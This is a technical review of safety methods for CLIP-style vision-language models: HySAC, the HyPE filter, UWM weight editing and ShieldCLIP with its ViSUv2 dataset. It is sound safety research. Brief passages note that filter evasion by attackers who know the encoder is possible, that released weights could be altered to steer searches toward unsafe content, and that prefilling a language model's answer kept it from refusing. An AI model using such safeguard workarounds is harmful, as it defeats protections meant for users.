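Content moderators need to distinguish safe from unsafe content, but redirection, as in Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, blurs that distinction. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes "awareness" in place of "unlearning". Its encoder, HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), still represents unsafe content but keeps it in a separate region. An operator can then detect unsafe content, steer searches away from it, or let authorised users find it.

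A later test supports the premise. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) embedded 23,172 safe and unsafe prompts and checked how often a prompt's five nearest neighbours had the same label. The share was 91.3% for HySAC, 77.8% for the original CLIP and 59.7% for Safe-CLIP. Chance would give about 50%, because the prompts come in safe-unsafe pairs, so Safe-CLIP has lost most of the distinction between safe and unsafe prompts.

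One encoder doesn't have to do both jobs, since a company could run Safe-CLIP for its search engine and the original CLIP for moderation. An encoder that can find unsafe images for a moderator can also find them for anyone else. Poppi and colleagues reply that any vision-language model, including CLIP, can be misused, and that their released code can't steer a query towards unsafe content. But someone who downloads the weights could add that step by writing code to rescale a vector. HySAC is also better than CLIP at finding unsafe images. Given an unsafe caption and a pool of safe and unsafe images, it ranked the matching unsafe image first 81.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for CLIP and 47.7% for Safe-CLIP.

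### A space with a centre

CLIP compares embeddings only by direction and ignores their length. HySAC also uses length. It is designed to place general content near a central point called the origin, specific content further out, and unsafe content furthest out.

Hierarchies like this need more room at the edge than flat space provides, because each general idea branches into many specific ones. A circle of radius $r$ has a circumference of $2\pi r$ on a flat plane, while on a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1 its circumference is $2\pi\sinh r$, which grows exponentially. At radius 10, the circumference is about 63 on the flat plane and about 69,000 on the hyperbolic one.

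HySAC uses the Lorentz model of hyperbolic space, which gives each point one extra coordinate. A point $p$ has ordinary coordinates $\tilde p$ and an extra one, $p_0=\sqrt{1/\kappa+\lVert\tilde p\rVert^2}$, where $-\kappa$ is the curvature. The distance between two points is

$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\cosh^{-1}\big(\kappa\,(p_0q_0-\tilde p\cdot\tilde q)\big)$$

Two points that are each 3 units from the origin, in perpendicular directions, would be 4.24 units apart on a flat plane. In hyperbolic space with $\kappa=1$, they are 5.31 units apart, not much less than the 6 units of the path through the origin. Distances in a family tree work similarly, since the path between two cousins runs through their shared grandparents.

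To place an input in this space, HySAC multiplies CLIP's vector by a learned number and applies the exponential map. This function keeps the vector's direction and turns its length into distance from the origin.

### The order of safe and unsafe

Training uses ViSU's quadruplets and aims for a fixed order of distance from the origin:

$$\text{safe text}\;\ll\;\text{safe image}\;\ll\;\text{unsafe text}\;\ll\;\text{unsafe image}$$

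Entailment cones enforce it. Each point $q$ has a cone that opens outwards, away from the origin, and anything that counts as a special case of $q$ should lie inside. The angle between the cone's axis and its side is

$$\omega(q)=\sin^{-1}\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert\tilde q\rVert}\right)$$

With $\kappa=1$, a point with $\lVert\tilde q\rVert=0.4$ has a cone of 30 degrees to each side, and one at 0.8 has a cone of 14.5 degrees. General concepts therefore cover more of the space. If $\phi$ is the angle at $q$ between the cone's axis and the line to the other point, the loss is

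$$\max\big(0,\ \phi-\eta\,\omega(q)\big)$$

with $\eta=1$. It is zero inside the cone and rises with the angle outside it. HySAC applies this loss to three links: the safe image must lie in the safe caption's cone, the unsafe caption in the safe image's cone, and the unsafe image in the unsafe caption's cone.

HySAC uses four contrastive losses to match both images in a quadruplet with both captions. These losses use negative distance instead of cosine similarity. Unlike Safe-CLIP, HySAC has no frozen reference model or preservation loss. Only its starting weights, the low-rank updates and the contrastive loss on safe pairs keep it close to the original CLIP.

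Placing captions before images makes sense because a caption leaves out most of what its image contains. The argument for placing safe content before unsafe content is that ViSU's unsafe captions are rewritten versions of its safe ones, so Poppi and colleagues treat the unsafe pairs as "specific cases or modified versions" of the safe pairs. A ViSU pair quoted by Maljkovic and colleagues nearly fits that description. Its safe caption describes a tiled bathroom with a toilet and sink, and its unsafe caption keeps the toilet and sink but adds blood and violence.

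The airplane pair from the Safe-CLIP paper doesn't fit, because an airplane crashing into a building is not a kind of airplane flying in a clear blue sky. The unsafe caption replaces the safe scene instead of adding to it. The middle link is odd even for pairs that do fit, because it ranks a detailed photograph as more general than a one-line unsafe caption. This contradicts the reason for putting captions before images.

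The order can still work for training, because the model only has to learn it, and the distances of HySAC's embeddings from the origin do form four separate peaks. But distance now reflects both how detailed the content is and how unsafe it is, so a very detailed harmless photograph and a vague unsafe one might end up equally far from the origin.

### Moving a query towards the origin

To make a search safe, HySAC shortens the query's vector, a step called traversal. For each of the four content types $X$, the system computes the mean distance $\mu_X$ from the origin and sets a boundary:

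$$\tau_X=\mu_X+\tanh\left(\frac{\mu_X-0.8}{\kappa}\right)+1$$

It then moves the query $q$ along the line from the origin $r$ until it reaches the boundary:

$$q^*=r+\tau_X\,\frac{q-r}{\lVert q-r\rVert}$$

The query's direction stays the same, and so does most of its subject. For an authorised search, the system can leave the query where it is or move it to the boundary for unsafe content.

Suppose the query is a caption about a stabbing in a kitchen. This example uses $\kappa=1$ and invented positions that are more spread out than HySAC's. The query starts 3 units from the origin and moves to a distance of 1.

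| Candidate | Distance from origin | Angle to query | Distance from query before | Distance from query after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the stabbing | 3.5 | 10° | 1.97 | 2.55 |
| Photograph of a kitchen | 1.5 | 30° | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| Photograph of a lighthouse | 1.5 | 90° | 3.86 | 1.96 |

The search first returns the stabbing and then the kitchen, as intended. But the lighthouse now also ranks above the stabbing. The closer a query gets to the origin, the less its direction matters, and at the origin the kitchen and lighthouse photographs would tie. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that traversal may affect relevance and say they couldn't measure this on real unsafe images, which have no matching safe versions.

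The HySAC paper's illustrations show captions changing from unsafe to safe as an image query moves toward the origin. However, the procedure allows each caption to appear only once along the path, so the captions must change to some extent anyway.

### Retrieval results

The table gives R@1 on the ViSU test set, in per cent. The pools for unsafe queries contain both safe and unsafe items.

| Model | Safe caption to photograph | Unsafe caption to safe photograph | Unsafe image to safe caption |
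|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 36.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 45.9 | 8.0 | 19.1 |
| Safe-CLIP retrained in hyperbolic space | 46.9 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| HySAC without the safe-to-unsafe cone | 51.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| HySAC | 49.8 | 30.5 | 42.1 |

The improvement on unsafe queries is large, and it depends on the link between safe images and unsafe captions. Hyperbolic space alone made Safe-CLIP worse. HySAC has an advantage over Safe-CLIP because the test moves HySAC's queries to the safe region. A service could do the same, so the comparison is a reasonable test of whole systems but a weaker test of the embeddings alone.

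It is harder to tell whether the curvature matters. A version of HySAC in flat space scored 2.1% on unsafe captions and 0.0% on unsafe images. But Poppi and colleagues used the hyperbolic version's settings for it, and the method is very sensitive to settings. Changing $\eta$ from 1 to 1.25 lowers the score on unsafe images from 42.1% to 3.6%. HySAC's embeddings also lie close to the origin, where a distance of about 0.53 separates safe images from unsafe ones. At the starting curvature of −1, a circle of that radius has a circumference only about 5% longer than on a flat plane. A flat version tuned separately might do much better.

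Poppi and colleagues also searched pools containing real unsafe images. These figures, converted from their safe shares, are the percentages of unsafe top results.

| Source of unsafe images | Caption to image: CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC | Image to caption: CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 21.8 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 66.7 | 24.8 | 15.6 |
| NSFW web addresses | 20.3 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 56.0 | 23.6 | 4.9 |
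| SMID | 44.8 | 16.6 | 19.9 | 40.9 | 34.4 | 2.1 |

HySAC beats Safe-CLIP in five of the six comparisons, with the widest margin when images are the queries. The exception is caption queries on SMID, the source with images of harm and discrimination. The numbers are comparable only within the table, since CLIP's rate for caption queries on NudeNet was far higher in the Safe-CLIP paper's version of this test.

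The result for synthetic images is also uncertain. When Poppi and colleagues compared encoders for the ShieldCLIP paper, HySAC returned unsafe captions for 74.9% of ViSU's unsafe images. But if it found the right safe caption 42.1% of the time, as in the first table, it could have returned unsafe captions for at most 57.9% of the images, so the two tests must have differed.

### Detecting unsafe images

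HySAC places safe and unsafe content at different distances from the origin, so it can classify an image by checking whether its distance exceeds a threshold. The tests used 1,000 nude images from NudeNet and a mixed set of 237 safe images and 205 unsafe ones showing nudity, blood and firearms. The results depend heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Accuracy on NudeNet | Accuracy on mixed set | Safe images flagged | Unsafe images missed |
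|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 99.5% | 59.7% | 43.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.53 | 89.2% | 78.5% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.54 | 59.6% | 75.4% | 3.6% | 23.1% |

In the paper's main comparison, HySAC scores 99.5% on NudeNet and 78.9% on the mixed set, ahead of all five other classifiers on both. No single threshold in this table produces both scores. The NudeNet score matches a threshold of 0.52, while the error rates reported with the mixed-set score match 0.53. At 0.53, HySAC scores below two of the other classifiers on NudeNet, including a simple classifier trained on ordinary CLIP embeddings, which scores 97.3%.

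That classifier may be better on the mixed set too. It flagged 0.1% of the safe images and missed 11.0% of the unsafe ones. With 237 safe and 205 unsafe images, those rates give an accuracy of about 95%, and HySAC's give about 88%. The paper reports 76.9% and 78.9%, which don't match its own error rates.

The safe images were also easy to classify. They came from PASS, a collection of photographs without people, so the test included no images of swimwear, surgery or breastfeeding. HySAC still flagged about one in six of them at 0.53. The experiment shows that HySAC can detect unsafe images, but ordinary CLIP embeddings already allow that. HySAC is distinctive because it combines detection with redirection in one model.

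### Retained general knowledge

Poppi and colleagues tested zero-shot accuracy on five datasets. CIFAR-10, Pascal VOC and Caltech-101 contain common objects, KITTI has street scenes, and CLEVR has computer-drawn shapes.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 88.9 | 93.6 |
| Pascal VOC | 78.3 | 76.5 | 81.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| KITTI | 21.7 | 29.4 | 32.6 |
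| CLEVR | 19.4 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| Average | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.7 |

HySAC outperforms Safe-CLIP on all five datasets and outperforms the original CLIP on average. Most of its gain over CLIP comes from KITTI, where CLIP does badly.

Safe-CLIP's average over the five datasets shows no loss, although Yousaf and colleagues found that Safe-CLIP training lowered scores by 22.1 points over eleven datasets. A test that misses forgetting on that scale can't establish that HySAC avoided it. The five datasets don't require telling apart types of flowers, dishes or car models, the kind of fine distinction on which Safe-CLIP lost most.

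HySAC also improved retrieval. On COCO, the share of captions whose photograph ranked in the top five rose from 61.1% to 75.1%, and on Flickr30k it rose from 87.3% to 93.2%. But fine-tuning CLIP on ViSU in hyperbolic space without the safety ordering gave 75.8% and 94.7%, so the gain comes from training on everyday captions, as it did with Safe-CLIP. The paper has no results for ImageNet, image generation or a model such as LLaVA, which is an important omission because HySAC has no preservation loss.

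### Generators and the prompt filter

Unlike Safe-CLIP, HySAC can't directly replace the text encoder in Stable Diffusion. Poppi and colleagues say the denoising network would need adapting to hyperbolic vectors.

Maljkovic and colleagues get around this by placing HySAC in front of the generator. Their detector, HyPE, uses HySAC's text encoder without changing it and learns a single number, a radius $R$. It flags a prompt as harmful if its distance from the origin is greater than $R$. With $d_i$ for the distances of $n$ harmless training prompts, training minimises

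$$\frac{1}{2}R^2+\frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ d_i-R)$$

The first term shrinks the radius, and the second penalises harmless prompts left outside it. At the minimum, the share of harmless prompts left outside equals $\nu R$, so a small $\nu$ (0.0325 in the paper) keeps false alarms on the training prompts rare.

The table gives precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful), recall (the share of harmful prompts flagged) and F1, which combines them. The last two rows use prompts altered to evade detection.

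| Test prompts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best F1 of five other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MMA | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MMA, altered | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| ViSU, altered | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

These are strong results for a detector with one trained parameter, although they depend mostly on HySAC's own training. HyPE was trained only on harmless prompts, but its encoder had already learned from ViSU's unsafe ones, so the ViSU score measures performance on familiar kinds of content. On SneakyPrompt, a precision of 0.68 means HyPE flagged about 44% of the harmless prompts. One of these describes a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man, which suggests that the detector struggles with harmless prompts that resemble sexual ones.

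HyPE caught 66% of 340 I2P prompts that tend to produce strongly sexual or violent images. The prompts it missed presumably looked innocuous, as many I2P prompts do. Attackers who know the encoder and the radius can also evade the filter. Recall fell from 0.99 to 0.12 as the attack put more weight on evasion, although Maljkovic and colleagues show altered prompts that had lost much of their harmful meaning.

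A second component, HyPS, rewrites flagged prompts. It estimates how much each word contributed to HyPE's decision, then deletes or replaces the words that contributed most, for example changing "naked" to "clothed". After deletion, HyPE accepted 85% of the prompts. Replacing words with antonyms from a thesaurus, or using a language model where the thesaurus had none, kept more of the meaning but lowered acceptance to 65%. Because HyPE also guided the rewriting, an image search is a better test. With 3,702 unsafe captions as queries, CLIP's top result was never safe before rewriting and was safe about 49% of the time afterwards, whichever method HyPS used.

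HySAC can filter prompts for an image generator without changing the generator, so ordinary prompts that pass the filter produce the same pictures as before. But anyone running the model on their own computer can remove the filter, and it doesn't stop harmless-looking prompts from producing unsafe images.

Maljkovic and colleagues also ran HySAC's text encoder inside Stable Diffusion v1.4. They justify this by the encoder's similarity to CLIP, which averages 0.907 on a scale where 1 means that both encoders arrange their inputs identically. Most of that average comes from the padding that fills out short prompts. For the words themselves, the similarity is 0.781, compared with 0.993 for Safe-CLIP. The experiment shows that the combination runs, but it does not establish image quality, because they counted nudity in the resulting images and reported no FID.

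Briglia's *Not All Latent Spaces Are Flat* describes a more direct answer, HyCon, which links a hyperbolic text encoder to existing generators through a small adapter. HyCon achieved the best results on four safety benchmarks with four generators. This shows that an adapter can connect a hyperbolic encoder to these generators, but HyCon's encoder, HyCoCLIP, lacks HySAC's safety training. Nobody has yet shown that an adapter would preserve HySAC's separation of safe and unsafe content.

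## Unsafe Weights Manipulation: editing the model without training

Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and HySAC all train CLIP further, and their safety tests concentrate on unsafe queries. In *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests neglect safe queries, which should also return safe results. They found that Safe-CLIP does worse on these than the original CLIP. Their method, Unsafe Weights Manipulation (UWM), is meant to make CLIP safer without training, by reversing the sign of selected weights.

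### The SafeGround metrics

The retrieval tests in the Safe-CLIP paper have two gaps. For unsafe queries, they count any safe item other than the assigned one as a miss. For safe queries, the pool contains only safe items, so the tests can't show whether a harmless query brings up an unsafe image.

D'Incà and colleagues replace the large pool with a choice between two items. Each of the four items in a ViSU quadruplet serves once as the query, and the model passes if the query is closer to the safe item of the other modality than to the unsafe one. This gives four preference scores. Five combined scores, called SafeGround, count a quadruplet only if the model passes several of these comparisons. The table gives all scores as percentages and includes those an encoder would get if its similarities were random.

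| Score | Condition for a pass | Random | CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P^t_s$ | Safe caption is closer to the safe image | 50.0 | 73.1 | 50.1 |
| $P^t_u$ | Unsafe caption is closer to the safe image | 50.0 | 5.2 | 19.0 |
| $P^v_s$ | Safe image is closer to the safe caption | 50.0 | 87.4 | 81.5 |
| $P^v_u$ | Unsafe image is closer to the safe caption | 50.0 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| Txt | Both images pass | 25.0 | 6.4 | 27.9 |
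| Img | Both captions pass | 25.0 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| PS | Both safe queries pass | 33.3 | 67.5 | 45.9 |
| PU | Both unsafe queries pass | 33.3 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| GS | All four queries pass | 8.3 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

These scores only partly separate safety from retrieval accuracy, although D'Incà and colleagues say they separate the two. CLIP scores 5.2% on unsafe captions because it matches them accurately to unsafe images. Damage that made its similarities more random would push this score up towards 50%, making the model look safer. A higher score on unsafe queries is therefore convincing evidence of safety only if the scores on safe queries do not fall.

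The scores also inherit ViSU's mismatched pairs and mislabelled images, so some of the apparent failures are harmless.

### How a safe search can return an unsafe image

Safe-CLIP did better than CLIP on unsafe queries and worse on safe ones. The biggest drop was for safe captions, from 73.1% to 50.1%, which is about chance level.

One of the paper's examples is the caption "A kitchen area with a stove, refrigerator and sink." CLIP matches it to the safe photograph, but Safe-CLIP matches it to the unsafe image. Suppose the unsafe image shows a similar kitchen with blood on the floor. The similarities below are invented.

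| Image | Similarity to the caption, CLIP | Similarity to the caption, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the kitchen | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Kitchen with blood on the floor | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Safe-CLIP is better than CLIP at finding the right photograph when all the candidates are safe, but it fails when the alternative is the unsafe counterpart. Forgetting therefore can't be the main reason for the failure, although D'Incà and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model forget useful knowledge.

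A simpler explanation is that the failure is a side effect of successful redirection. If redirection works perfectly, the image of the bloody kitchen has the same embedding as the safe photograph, so the caption matches both equally well. SafeR-CLIP may therefore fail in the same way, although D'Incà and colleagues didn't test it.

This problem affects image search but not image generation, which has no pool of images to search. If an image library contains unsafe pictures, a search for kitchens could now return one that the original CLIP would have ranked lower. The operator might avoid this by encoding the queries with Safe-CLIP and the stored images with the original CLIP, since Safe-CLIP's losses train each new encoder to match the original frozen encoder for the other modality.

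### Finding the weights and reversing them

UWM uses examples of safe and unsafe content only to measure how CLIP responds to them. D'Incà and colleagues draw 400 quadruplets from ViSU's training set for each of the twenty categories, or about 8,000 in all. Drawing a different sample changed the GS score by only about 0.1 points. They process the image encoder and the text encoder separately.

The first step is to estimate how much information flows through each weight. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the weight that connects input $i$ of a layer to output $j$, and let $\lVert z_i\rVert$ be the size of the activation (the signal) at input $i$. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the weight's score is

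$$\phi_{ij}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert z_k\rVert\,|\theta_{kj}|\right)\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert z_i\rVert\,|\theta_{ik}|\right)$$

The first bracket measures how much output $j$ receives from all the inputs, and the second measures how much input $i$ sends to all the outputs. A weight therefore scores highly if both amounts are large for the input and output it connects.

The second step averages this score over the unsafe examples $D_u$ and, separately, over the safe examples $D_s$. It divides by the standard deviation $\sigma(z_i)$ of the input's activation, so that inputs with steadier signals count for more:

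$$\Phi^{\text{uns}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{z\in D_u}\frac{\phi_{ij}}{\sigma(z_i)},\qquad \Phi^{\text{sf}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{z\in D_s}\frac{\phi_{ij}}{\sigma(z_i)},\qquad \Phi_{ij}=\frac{\Phi^{\text{uns}}_{ij}}{\Phi^{\text{sf}}_{ij}}$$

A weight with an unsafe score of 0.6 and a safe score of 0.2 gets a ratio of 3. A weight that scores 0.9 on both gets a ratio of only 1, even though its unsafe score is higher. In the text encoder, UWM also multiplies the ratio by the weight's magnitude, $|\theta_{ij}|$.

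The third step selects the smallest set of weights in each layer that together hold a share $\tau=0.02$ of the layer's total score. (The formula printed in the paper would instead require a single weight to hold 98% of the total, which is presumably a mistake.) UWM then replaces each selected weight with

$$\hat\theta_{ij}=\alpha\,\theta_{ij},\qquad \alpha=-1$$

With an input of 2, a weight of 0.4 used to add 0.8 to the output and now subtracts 0.8. Setting $\alpha=0$ would only remove its contribution.

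D'Incà and colleagues don't report what share of the weights UWM changes, but it is at most about 2% of each edited layer, because UWM selects the weights with the highest scores. UWM edits one kind of layer in each encoder. In ViT-L/14, it changes at most about 2.2 million of roughly 428 million weights, or 0.5% of the model, even if it edits every block.

### Safety and retained knowledge

The main comparison uses CLIP ViT-L/14 and includes gradient pruning, a simpler editing method that removes the weights with the largest gradients on a loss that would make CLIP less safe. All figures are percentages, and the retrieval columns give R@1 on ViSU.

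| Model | Zero-shot accuracy, 17 datasets | Safe caption to photograph | Unsafe caption to safe photograph | Unsafe image to safe caption | PS | PU | GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 72.7 | 36.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 67.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Gradient pruning | 56.3 | 30.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 67.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| UWM | 61.3 | 30.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 67.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 54.2 | 45.9 | 7.9 | 20.3 | 45.9 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

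UWM kept safe queries about as safe as before and lost 11.4 points of accuracy, compared with 18.5 for Safe-CLIP. It made unsafe queries only slightly safer. With UWM, an unsafe caption was still closer to the unsafe image in 88.3% of quadruplets, compared with 94.8% for the original CLIP and 81.0% for Safe-CLIP.

After the edit, images of both kinds match safe captions more often: $P^v_s$ rose from 87.4% to 91.4% for safe images, and $P^v_u$ rose from 7.6% to 20.5% for unsafe ones. Random damage would have lowered the score for safe images, so damage alone doesn't explain these gains. The edit seems to have specifically weakened the model's tendency to match images with unsafe captions.

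The loss of knowledge is still serious even without training, especially for fine distinctions. Accuracy on Flowers102 fell from 79.3% to 52.3%, almost as low as Safe-CLIP's 50.7%. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 54.4% on car models and from 32.6% to 11.3% on aircraft models, where Safe-CLIP scored 16.6%. UWM had its largest advantage over Safe-CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, where it scored 57.2% compared with Safe-CLIP's 34.4%.

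UWM compares less well with SafeR-CLIP. On the eleven datasets that Yousaf and colleagues used, UWM's average works out at 61.7%, which is 12.2 points below CLIP in the same experiments. SafeR-CLIP lost 14.1 points in Yousaf and colleagues' experiments. The losses are similar, but SafeR-CLIP found the right safe photograph for 27.9% of unsafe captions, compared with 3.5% for UWM. Although the experiments were separate, differences in setup are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

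D’Incà and colleagues also applied UWM to two smaller CLIP models, to two other encoders (CoCa and SigLIP) and to Safe-CLIP itself.

| Model | PS before | PS after | PU before | PU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.2 | 59.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| CoCa | 76.6 | 74.8 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| SigLIP | 70.7 | 68.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
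| Safe-CLIP | 45.9 | 47.4 | 8.2 | 9.0 |

The score for unsafe queries rose for all six models, but by less than a point for four of them. The score for safe queries fell for four of the six, so UWM can also make a model less safe on safe inputs, though by much less than Safe-CLIP's training does.

### How many weights to change, and where

The supplement to *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (2026) varies each part of the method. Raising $\tau$ from 0.0005 to 0.03 steadily increased the safety scores and lowered ordinary retrieval. Moving $\alpha$ from −1 back towards 1 lowered the safety scores and improved retrieval. The paper chose $\tau=0.02$ as the best compromise. The trade-off is therefore adjustable, but no setting gives large safety gains without reducing ordinary retrieval.

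The choice of layer mattered even more. Each block of an encoder has an attention part, which combines information from different words or image patches, and two fully connected layers. Editing either fully connected layer in the text encoder cut R@1 for matching safe images to their captions from 39.8% to 3.1% or less. Editing the first fully connected layer in the image encoder cut it to zero. The best combination was editing the second fully connected layer in the image encoder and the attention output layer in the text encoder.

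The table shows the effect of changing other parts of the method.

| Version | Safe image to caption | PS | GS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 39.8 | 67.5 | 1.2 |
| UWM | 32.0 | 67.8 | 4.5 |
| Text encoder only | 32.5 | 66.3 | 4.0 |
| Image encoder only | 39.4 | 68.5 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe score only, no comparison with safe content | 30.6 | 64.3 | 3.4 |
| Weight size left out | 38.0 | 70.1 | 1.9 |
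| No adaptive selection | 16.2 | 61.0 | 13.0 |

Nearly all the safety gain and damage come from editing the text encoder, where UWM changes at most about 140,000 weights. Much of the effect also depends on choosing large weights. Without that preference, the edit did almost no damage but improved safety little. The model in the last row has by far the highest GS score, but it lost more than half its ability to match ordinary images with captions.

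### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Yousaf and colleagues dismiss UWM in one sentence of the SafeR-CLIP paper, saying it offers "limited improvements in safety" and fails to generalise across tasks, but they report no test of it. D'Incà and colleagues' own results support the first criticism, since Safe-CLIP does better than UWM on every measure of unsafe queries.

The second criticism is harder to judge. Beyond retrieval and classification, D'Incà and colleagues tried only one task, captioning ViSU's unsafe images with LLaVA-1.5-13B. METEOR measures how closely the model's captions match reference captions.

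| Image encoder in LLaVA | NSFW captions | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 31.7% | 0.26 |
| CLIP with UWM | 21.9% | 0.23 |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% | 0.26 |
| Safe-CLIP with UWM | 3.5% | 0.24 |

UWM also reduced unsafe content in captions, but Safe-CLIP removed more of it and preserved caption quality better. UWM looks more useful here as an addition to Safe-CLIP than as a replacement. Editing the image encoder helped, which is odd because the same edit lowered the GS score when the researchers tested it alone. The edit may have made LLaVA's descriptions vaguer, which would fit the lower METEOR score.

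The tests leave out image generation, the most natural test for UWM because the method works mainly through the text encoder. The safety tests use only ViSU, which also supplied the calibration examples, and include no real unsafe photographs. The claim that UWM "lacks generalization" is therefore too strong, but nobody has shown that it generalises well.

### Is unsafe knowledge stored in particular weights?

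UWM can remove unsafe content without damaging other knowledge only if some weights matter much more for unsafe content than for everything else. Researchers who edit weights in language models and image generators make similar assumptions about other kinds of knowledge. D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that a single weight may encode overlapping knowledge, which makes unsafe weights hard to isolate in a large model.

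The results give the assumption some support. Choosing weights by the ratio of unsafe to safe scores made the model safer and did less damage than choosing them by the unsafe score alone. But it also selected weights in the text encoder's fully connected layers that the model needed for nearly everything, so a high ratio is poor evidence that a weight is dispensable. A better test would be to flip the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size in the same layers, but the paper doesn't include this control.

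The assumption may also be wrong for many of the twenty categories. If a model can recognise a stabbing from what it learned about knives and blood in harmless pictures, it doesn't need any weights specific to stabbings. Nudity might be concentrated in fewer weights, because it has a distinctive appearance and vocabulary, but D'Incà and colleagues don't report results by category.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) edits the same CLIP model under a weaker assumption. It splits a weight matrix into separate directions using singular value decomposition:

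$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each direction $k$ can draw on every weight in the matrix, and $\sigma_k$ sets its strength. Unsafe content can therefore share weights with safe content, as long as it has its own directions. A language model rates how closely each direction relates to seven unsafe categories, such as violence and sexual content, so the method needs no calibration images or captions. The method removes directions that score 4 or more by setting $\sigma_k$ to 0, and reverses those that score 3 by setting $\sigma_k$ to −1. Reversing the less clearly unsafe directions is surprising, since mistakenly reversing a direction could do more harm than removing it.

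Work on models that answer questions about images provides a looser parallel. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) locates internal channels linked to unsafe behaviour and projects out the subspace they span. In LLaVA-OneVision, this cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 45.7% to 7.0%. However, those attacks test whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model could have a separable mechanism for compliance even if its knowledge of what a stabbing looks like is spread across the whole network.

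## ShieldCLIP: redirecting only what is unsafe

ShieldCLIP, which several of the Safe-CLIP researchers published in September 2026, goes back to training with redirection. It keeps much of Safe-CLIP's design but changes which inputs the training redirects.

Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and HySAC treat every machine-made caption and image in ViSU as unsafe because they were meant to be, but often they aren't. A language model may write a harmless caption despite its instructions, and a harmful caption may describe something a picture can't show. Poppi and colleagues mention a caption about fraud whose image is an ordinary office scene. Safe-CLIP would move that image's embedding, although the image contains nothing to remove. ShieldCLIP labels the caption and the image separately for safety and moves only the embeddings of those labelled unsafe.

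### A label for each caption and each image

The labels come with a new dataset, ViSUv2, which has 195,000 quadruplets. The real photographs and captions come from COCO (165,000) and Flickr30k (30,000). For each caption, the team found the 50 most similar entries in a list of 578 harmful concepts, picked one at random, and had the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B work it into the caption. Choosing among similar concepts should produce fewer mismatches like ViSU's robber and snowboarder. The team supplied the first few words of the model's answer to keep it from refusing. An image generator then produced an image from the new caption.

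LLaMA-3.1-8B also labelled each new caption as safe or unsafe. NudeNet and Q16 checked each image, and an image counted as unsafe if either classifier flagged it.

| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% |

By these labels, the old assumption is wrong about at least one item in 47.7% of pairs, though most of those pairs do contain one unsafe item. The assumption is wrong about 39.3% of images and 17.2% of captions.

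### How reliable the labels are

Twenty people checked 1,000 of the generated pairs, with three people judging each pair. The majority agreed with the automatic label for 86% of captions and 81% of images. If those rates held across the dataset, about 27,000 captions and 37,000 images would have the wrong label.

If a harmless image is wrongly labelled unsafe, training redirects it, which is the fault ShieldCLIP was meant to correct. An unsafe image labelled safe gets a preservation loss, so training protects an association it should weaken. The paper doesn't report how many errors were of each kind, but the sample had equal numbers of all four label combinations, so about 500 images were labelled safe. Even if all 190 disagreements about images fell among those 500, 62% of the "safe" labels would still be right, and the equivalent figure for captions is 72%. Using the labels is therefore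 better than ignoring them, though in the worst case more than a third of the "safe" images would be unsafe.

Some of the disagreement probably has no right answer. In *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two or three people labeled each of 12,932 images, and their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One of ViSUv2's "safe" captions is "A savage devours the contents of the fridge", which many people would find offensive.

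Qu and colleagues found that image classifiers have an average F1 near 0.8 on sexual and shocking content but score below 0.6 on hate, harassment and self-harm, so ViSUv2's "safe" label is probably least reliable for hateful images and images of self-harm. They also found that NudeNet is less effective on generated images than on real ones.

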